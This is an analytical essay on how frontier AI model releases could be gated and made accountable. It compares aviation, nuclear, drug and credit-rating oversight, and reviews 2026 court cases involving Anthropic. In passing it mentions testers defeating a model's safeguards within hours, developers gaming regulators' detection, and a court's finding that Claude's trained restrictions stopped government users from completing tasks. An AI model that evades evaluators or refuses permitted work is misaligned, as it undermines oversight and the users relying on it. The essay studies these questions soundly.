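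The 737 MAX was competing with a new Airbus model, and Boeing wanted it certified quickly. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. Boeing had meanwhile given more power to software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Important FAA officials did not know about the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

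The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had much the same incentives as Boeing. In a 2016 company survey that the House Transportation Committee later disclosed, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and set penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX does not fit the prediction that a public regulator will be too cautious. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Officials had reason to fear delay, because it would hurt one of America's largest exporters and Congress had repeatedly pressed them to delegate more. A regulator has little reason to fear delay only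 when those it hurts can't complain effectively. Frontier AI developers can do so very effectively, especially if they can persuade politicians that each week of delay helps China.

Aviation regulators had decades of engineering standards to draw on. An FAA engineer who knew how MCAS worked could have recognised its reliance on a single sensor as a serious fault, but an AI official with complete access to a model might still not know whether it was dangerous. Delegating safety judgements to the developer's own staff is therefore an even worse idea in AI than in aviation, because outsiders would find it harder to recognise a bad judgement afterwards.

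### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other operators, and it grades the plant from 1 to 5. It tells the industry's chief executives the grades but doesn't publish them. INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

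The operators also have a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Under federal law, an accident at one plant can require every operator to pay more than $100 million per reactor toward the damages.

American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Plants that break down less are usually safer, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, deserves only part of the credit because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of INPO's influence more clearly. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior management was at fault, and the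 top executives soon left. Criticism from other operators had much more effect once a public regulator had closed the plant.

Both bodies sometimes missed dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

The nuclear utilities that founded INPO could help one another run their reactors better without losing customers, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices. AI developers compete for the same customers and keep much of what they know about their models secret. Private grades like INPO's would also be of little use to a hospital deciding which model to trust.

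Shared liability would be easier to copy. If every frontier developer had to pay part of the damages from a catastrophe caused by any of them, each would have more to lose from approving a rival's dangerous model, and less reason to trade favours. Congress would have to impose this, because careful companies would not volunteer to cover the damages caused by careless ones.

### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

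Drug companies have paid for part of the FDA's work since 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and fees covered roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. In return, the FDA aims to review 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug, whereas OpenAI's June blueprint would let a developer release its model if the reviewer missed the deadline.

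The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1 to 3.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

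However, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter's group found a similar pattern in later work. Together, the studies suggest that the fees and deadlines corrected the FDA's excessive caution but also led it to rush some approvals. An AI law could reduce that risk by allowing one short extension when evaluators have found a specific problem.

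*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites the FDA as a system in which companies pay for a review but a public agency decides the result. The companies still have some influence, because the FDA negotiates its performance targets with industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. An AI agency would be more vulnerable in similar negotiations because only a handful of companies would pay its fees, compared with hundreds for the FDA.

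AI models also differ from drugs. Drug reviewers get years of trial data on a substance that stays the same. If they approve a harmful drug, the injuries usually accumulate patient by patient and the agency can withdraw the drug, while an AI model could cause most of its harm in a single attack. Philipson's figures therefore don't show that faster reviews of AI would be worth the risk.

### Who chooses the tester

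A developer that cannot influence the gatekeeper may still influence the evidence the gatekeeper relies on. If several evaluators are qualified, the developer can hire the most lenient, a practice known as evaluator shopping. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A federal inquiry later reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were downgraded.

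The best-known AI evaluators have largely avoided this problem by refusing the developers' money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit is taking no payment for six weeks of work inside the company, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. But these evaluators still depend on developers for access. Developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Governments can be in the same position. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

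Under the terms Transluce published, the evaluators' staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce may tell the public what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which makes refusing somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI.

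Apollo Research accepted similar limits in a four-month project at OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

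OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

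Anthropic has given METR broader access, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. A weakness of the two companies' plans is that each company chooses its own examiners. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing sources, that both have also sought significant control over what evaluators publish. To protect trade secrets, negotiators discussed barring an evaluator's embedded staff from working at two labs at once. That would be reasonable if there were plenty of evaluators, but with only a few, it could tie each team to one lab and leave new labs with nobody to hire.

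### Careers and friendships

Most people who can evaluate a frontier model learned how at or near the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar connections throughout the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluators, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Many members also rely on donors from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

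These ties could distort judgement in opposite directions. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab may be too lenient with it, while one whose donors fear catastrophe may exaggerate the danger. METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's risk assessments twice despite its ties to the company. But the public sees reports only from evaluators that the labs have given access, and cannot know what an evaluator the labs liked less would have found.

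*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's published minimum conditions for independent evaluation. The employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it. The conditions also cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Large sums may be at stake. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, another of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down.

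*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* recommends a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, a public register of conflicts, and limits on other paid work for the same client. American accounting law has similar rules, and since 2002 it has generally required auditors to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client. A year is a long time in AI, and a strict rule might deter good engineers from becoming evaluators. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, so excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the work, according to the paper. A narrower rule would bar people only from judging companies in which they own shares and those companies' direct competitors. Evaluators could also be paid well enough to accept a waiting period.

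### Taking the choice away from the developer

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. In a two-year trial with 473 factories, researchers put 233 under a new system. According to 3ie, which funds and reviews development research, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

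In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The repeat inspections probably helped a great deal, but they would be the hardest part to copy for AI. An inspector can check a reading by measuring the chimney again, whereas two honest, competent evaluators may disagree about a model.

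Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI:

1. A designation body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kind of work.
2. The law makes companies pay into a common fund under a separate administrator.
3. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the assessment, and a committee chooses among the qualified bids on quality before cost.
4. The company can object to an evaluator that has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill, but cannot pick another.
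5. The fund pays for completed stages of the work, regardless of the result.
6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the first evaluator can veto.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could benefit from a larger market for evaluation, but the design would still remove the developer's main source of leverage. The design is weakest where few evaluators are qualified. If only three teams can test a model for biological risks, rotating the work among them gives little protection against views or friendships that all three share. For the most important releases, the fund could pay two teams to work separately and publish their disagreements.

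In 2010 the Senate voted for a comparable reform of credit ratings, under which a board would assign rating agencies to securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and issuers still choose their agencies. California took a first step for AI in September 2026, when it enacted a law that lets the state designate independent verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to use one.

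### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would write and enforce detailed rules and develop tests.

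The companies would choose their regulator, so they might shop for the most lenient one. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version, answers that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because government would measure whether each achieved the required results and revoke the licence of any that didn't. A regulator that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour would win customers, so the market would reward better methods, which a single agency does not do.

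This answer depends on government being able to measure results. Car crashes happen often enough for it to compare one regulator's clients with another's, but catastrophes are too rare. If 20 frontier releases a year each carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the expected wait for the first would be 50 years, and a careless regulator could keep a perfect record for decades. Government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise that the scheme was meant to get from the private sector.

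Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent for competition among gatekeepers. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. AI regulators would be under more pressure than rating agencies, because one with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its revenue if it offended one and that client left.

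How government pays the private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. AI companies would learn how hard the regulators were looking and behave just well enough to avoid detection, so the regulators would earn little and stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found. Government could check this by giving them models with planted faults. The paper also notes that AI companies might buy the regulators, which a licence could forbid.

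This kind of market seems better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI for hiring or lending, where mistakes happen often enough to measure. Frontier developers are too few, and their observable failures too rare, for competition to show which regulators are good.

### Whether strict rules protect the firms that propose them

David Sacks suspects the opposite, that large companies ask for strict rules because their rivals can't afford to comply. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Fixed costs are the simplest way this could happen. An assessment costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but 4 per cent from one with $500 million.

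Other industries provide some supporting evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent in the short run after the European Union's 2018 privacy law took effect. The market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google gained relative to smaller suppliers, although the law applied to all of them. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it began in 2007 and has about 3,200 now. Mergers and the financial crisis explain part of that fall, so compliance costs can't explain all of it.

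The commercial conflict over strict AI rules is mainly about openness rather than company size. Meta and Nvidia are both large, but their chief executives opposed the federal standards body. As Sacks points out, a company that publishes weights cannot comply with a rule about monitoring users or withdrawing a dangerous version. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell closed models at the frontier, so they could gain from such a rule even if it exempted every start-up. Legislators should therefore check whether each safeguard in a bill reduces a danger or merely requires what closed-model companies already do.

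Large companies can also gain from weak rules. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the state laws and let evaluators certify themselves. A bill like that helps an established company by replacing stricter or less predictable obligations, and a campaign against strict rules would not prevent this kind of gain.

None of this shows whether a given rule is justified, because a company may propose a rule that both helps it and protects the public. A maker of safe cars, for example, might ask for compulsory brakes. Lawmakers can remove much of the benefit to the company by how they divide the costs. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application, and an AI law could charge developers in proportion to revenue, as FINRA does with part of its fees.

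Access to evaluators may matter more to a newcomer than the fee. The leading labs have worked with METR and Apollo for years, and those groups have little spare time. If the law required an independent evaluation and left each company to find its own evaluator, a new firm with the money and a safe model could still be unable to launch. A common fund that assigned evaluators in order of application would give the new firm the same access as its established rivals.

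## How a release decision can be made accountable

A gatekeeper with no stake in a decision can still get it wrong. Its decisions are accountable if the people they affect can find out who decided and why, and can get a mistake corrected. An outsider could check seven things:

- whether the gatekeeper published its criteria before the developer submitted the model;
- whether a named person or board made the decision;
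- whether there was a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the gatekeeper misses it;
- whether the developer got written reasons that connect the test results to the criteria;
- whether rival models with similar results got the same treatment;
- whether someone else could overturn the decision while the model was still worth selling;
- whether the gatekeeper faces consequences for wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals.

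The June letter that forced Anthropic's models offline clearly passes only one of these checks, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed it.

Consequences for bad decisions are the hardest part to arrange, because wrong refusals attract so little notice. A yearly public review could make both wrong refusals and wrong approvals easier to see. For each refusal, it would record whether an equally capable model went on sale elsewhere and whether anyone misused it. For each approval, it would list serious incidents and any warning that testers missed. The review would reveal a good deal about everyday hacking but little about very rare catastrophes. Someone outside the gatekeeper should write it, as in American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can fault the FAA for certifying the aircraft.

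### Giving reasons without giving away secrets

The full reasons for blocking the release of a model that can hack might include the prompts that defeat its safeguards and a working attack on real software. They might also reveal the developer's trade secrets or the source of an intelligence report. But if the gatekeeper gives no reasons, the developer can't repair the model and outsiders can't judge the decision.

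Redaction solves much of this problem. A gatekeeper could publish the fact that testers got past the safeguards in six hours when its criteria require them to hold for a hundred, and withhold the method. Anthropic's June framework has redaction rules for developers that would suit a gatekeeper too. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or security, but must note what kind of material they removed. An outside evaluator then comments on whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk as they would with all the information. The gatekeeper could publish the withheld method once the developer has fixed the fault, much as security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

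The developer needs more detail than the public, and there is rarely a good reason to hide a jailbreak from the company that has to fix it. There may be good reason to withhold classified intelligence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence behind the president's order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site, and let the company respond. A judge can read the classified evidence in private, but then hears only the government's side. A lawyer with a security clearance could challenge that evidence on the developer's behalf without showing it to the company. The lawyer would also need an engineer with a clearance, because most lawyers can't judge whether a reported jailbreak gives attackers anything new.

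Members of Congress can also check secret decisions. The intelligence committees already receive classified briefings, and a law could require the gatekeeper to send them the full file within days of every refusal, and of every approval that its own testers opposed. The committees could not reverse a decision, but they could notice if one company kept getting harsher treatment than its rivals. In June, four House members had to ask Lutnick for basic facts in a public letter.

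### Anthropic's safeguards against overreach

Anthropic's framework lists four violations for which an agency could block models, and suggests several ways to keep the agency from abusing that power.

One option is to require the agency to ask a court for a fine or ban instead of imposing one itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the court could hear the case on a fast track, or the agency could issue a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework doesn't specify the period, but federal courts already have a comparable rule, under which an emergency order issued without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. If that rule had covered the export letter of June 12, the Commerce Department would have needed a judge's agreement by June 26. Officials could no longer keep a model offline just by doing nothing.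 But a judge with only two weeks to understand a frontier model may well extend the order out of caution.

Under another option, the agency could act only on the four listed violations. A judge can check fairly easily whether an evaluator owned shares in the developer or had only three days with the model. Deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough is much harder, and the framework leaves that question to the developer and its evaluator. A compromise would let the agency's own testers trigger a second independent evaluation when they find a danger that no one else has found, with a short hold on the release during it.

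The framework also suggests that the agency apply the same standards to all covered models of equivalent capability. The agency could not favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. A developer could challenge a remedy in an expedited court case, and one whose model had been blocked could ask why a rival's similar model was still on sale. The judge would have to compare confidential test results from both companies to answer that, so the law should give the court access to them.

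### What courts can review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can set aside an agency decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", if it exceeds the agency's powers, or if the agency skipped a required step. The agency has to show that it considered the evidence and explain how the evidence led to its decision. The court normally considers only the explanation the agency gave at the time and ignores any that the agency's lawyers come up with later.

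Judges are reluctant to second-guess an agency's technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An estimate of what criminals could do with a new model would probably count as such a prediction. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what a statute means. A developer would therefore do better to argue that the agency lacked the power to block its model, or failed to follow the required procedure, than to argue that the model is safe.

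The Commerce Department's export control decisions largely escape this review because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials exceeded their legal powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company that the department had blacklisted lost at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, because it could not show that the department had clearly violated the act. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented use of export law. That helps anyone who sues over the order, but a new and doubtful reading of a statute is not necessarily a clear violation. Congress could end the uncertainty by subjecting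 export orders against AI models to ordinary review.

### Two courts, one dispute

Two lawsuits over a different action against Anthropic give some idea of how far judges defer when the government invokes national security. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

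On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. The government offered no evidence that the company could do this. Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before deployment. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

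Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no warning or chance to respond. She relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit (2026) had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company on a Pentagon list of military-linked firms. The government must notify a company before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. The Pentagon had little basis for claiming secrecy, since it had filed its whole record on the public docket.

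In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other statute. That statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred Claude from an operation overseas. It did not require a hostile motive. The statute lets officials give notice afterwards in urgent cases, and the court thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair hearing. On speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

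CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, cites the majority's call for "more deference" on national security assessments. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to deal with saboteurs and spies who act by deception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the deferential approach. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product.

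Differences between the statutes explain some of the disagreement. The judges also viewed similar facts with very different levels of trust. Lin's reading seems better supported on sabotage, because the government had abandoned its main claim. The D.C. Circuit's point about refusals is harder to dismiss, since an army needs to know what its software will do.

Neither ruling concerned a ban on selling a model to the public. The case for deference is weaker there, because the military has a good claim to choose its own software but not the software private businesses use. Yet one argument from the case could be extended to such a ban. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority worried that Claude was unpredictable, and one called it "a fundamental black box". The same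 is true of every frontier model, so if unpredictability alone justified an order, officials could use it against any developer they chose, and only a rule of equal treatment would restrain them.

The cases were also slow by the standards of AI. The California court granted Anthropic a preliminary order in the spring, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse emergency relief. It described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Even on an expedited schedule, it decided the case 200 days after Anthropic filed. The June export order lasted 18 days, so the same court would probably not have ruled on even an emergency request before the order ended.

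On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the second statute stands for now.

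### Whether a release licence restrains speech

A developer could also argue that a licence to publish a model is a prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the presumption is not absolute, and in 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed similar information. Officials who try to suppress an open-weight model may face the same problem if a rival publishes an equivalent.

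The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals court panel held that requiring an export licence before posting encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the court never settled the question. Model weights are also less like ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

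A company that sells access through its own servers doesn't publish its weights, so it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. A rule that targets hacking ability should therefore have a fair chance in court, while a rule about a model's political opinions should have almost none.

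Good procedure would further improve a law's chances of surviving a court challenge. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that such a board must bear the burden of proof, must approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and must get a prompt ruling from a judge. Courts might not require all of this for a licence unrelated to a model's message. But Anthropic's option of temporary orders and court enforcement comes close to the *Freedman* rules, so adopting it would make a law easier to defend.

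### Private bodies with public power

The Constitution also limits how far Congress can let a private organisation exercise government power. The leading recent dispute involves FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In 2022 it sanctioned a member firm, Alpine Securities, and ordered it to stop breaking FINRA's rules. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. FINRA then moved to expel the firm for disobeying the order, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Alpine could ask the SEC to review the expulsion, but only after it took effect.

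In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were unanimous on this point but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers* explains that expulsion would have driven Alpine out of business long before the SEC could act, so a private body would in effect have made the final decision. FINRA could continue its case against the firm in the meantime. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* reports that the dissenting judge would have gone further, because the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions.

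The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. FINRA has since changed its rules so that the SEC must review a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect, and a district court has dismissed Alpine's broader constitutional claims, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate what telephone companies pay into a subsidy fund, because the company only gave advice and a federal agency made the decisions.

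An AI standards body could therefore test models and recommend a refusal, but a government official should confirm the refusal before it becomes binding. A start-up with only one model would have the strongest claim under *Alpine*, because a refusal could destroy the company. Google would survive a refusal, but its model might be obsolete before an appeal ended. Confirmation would be a weak safeguard if the official approved every recommendation without reviewing it. Requiring the official to answer the developer's written objections would make such automatic approval harder.

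SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would avoid these limits because the government would give it no power. A developer that disliked its verdict could challenge it only under its contract with SAFA or antitrust law.

### One refusal under five arrangements

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can break into corporate networks. Testers find a general way around the model's safeguards in six hours and judge the safeguards too weak. The company replies that real attackers would need much longer. The table compares a refusal by the company's leadership with refusals by four outside gatekeepers. It assumes that the federally overseen body works like FINRA, that the agency has a licensing law and follows ordinary administrative procedure, and that the export order resembles June's.

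| | Developer | SAFA as planned | Federally overseen body | Statutory agency | Export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria known beforehand | Yes, but the company can change them | Planned, not yet public | Yes, with the overseer's approval | Yes, in published rules | No |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive or safety committee | Not settled | The body's board, then a federal official | Agency head | Commerce Secretary |
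| Deadline | None | Not stated | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | None |
| Written reasons | Internal only | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not given in June |
| Equal treatment | Each company has its own standard | Perhaps among members | Same rules for all covered developers | Same rules, which a court can enforce | One company at a time |
| Appeal | None outside the company | Not stated | Overseer, then a court | Court | Court, on narrow grounds |
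| Cost of a wrong refusal | Lost sales | Possible antitrust suit | Reversal, usually without damages | Reversal, usually without damages | Withdrawal, usually without damages |
| Cost of a wrong approval | Lawsuits, perhaps a state fine | Lost reputation, perhaps lawsuits | Discipline by the overseer | Hearings in Congress | Officials answer to Congress if they fail to act |

In this example, the disagreement is about whether six hours is long enough. A statutory agency or an overseen body could settle that by publishing a required number of hours in advance, and the appeal would then be about whether the testers had measured the hours fairly. Under an export order, the company might not learn that the six-hour result was the reason. If the company decides alone and managers overrule its testers, the testers can take their objection only to a regulator, under a whistleblower law.

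SAFA could settle most of the details it has left open before it launches, without help from Congress. It should first specify who makes the decision. 李 reports that the people under consideration as scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. SAFA may not have approached either. Both know the subject well, but a published rule should keep anyone with Christiano's role at OpenAI out of decisions about OpenAI's models, and probably about its rivals' models too.

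In all five arrangements, it is easier to challenge a refusal than an approval. A developer refused a release knows at once that it has lost money, and it has lawyers ready to sue. A hospital worried about an approved model would struggle to get its case heard. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors to the FDA's rules on an abortion drug because they could not show that the rules had injured them. An easy partial remedy is to let the gatekeeper's chief tester publish a dissent, redacted where necessary, when the decision-maker approves a model against the tester's advice.

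### Liability after approval

Suppose the company strengthens the safeguards and the agency approves the model. Six months later, a criminal gets past the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and two patients die. The criminal is liable but may be abroad or penniless, so the families will probably sue the developer.

Approval of a release would not normally protect the developer from liability. In most American product cases, compliance with a safety regulation is evidence that the maker was careful, but a jury can still find the product defective. Congress can change this, and has made different choices for different products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the law on medical devices blocks most state-law claims over the design of a device that the FDA has individually approved. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let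 a musician who had lost her arm keep a verdict against a drug company, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

Anthropic's framework takes the *Wyeth* side, stating that compliance with a federal regime should not itself create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. The best argument for this is that the developer usually knows more than the agency and keeps learning after approval. If approval ended its liability, it would have less reason to look for new jailbreaks. A developer can fairly object that it would pay for the review and then face a jury that might weigh the same risks differently. A middle course would protect a developer only if it disclosed everything it knew and has not weakened the model's safeguards since. Michigan adopted a similar rule for drugs in the 1990s but repealed it in 2023.

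The families would still have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the attack, and the company would blame the criminal. The SAFE AI Act might not help the families, because it concerns actions that nobody intended a model to take, and here the model did what the criminal wanted.

The testers might be liable too. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI evaluator that carelessly vouched for a safeguard could face a similar claim, and few non-profits could pay the damages. FINRA has broad immunity from damages for its regulatory work, and Congress might give an AI body the same protection to attract evaluators, but the body would then have less to lose from a careless approval.

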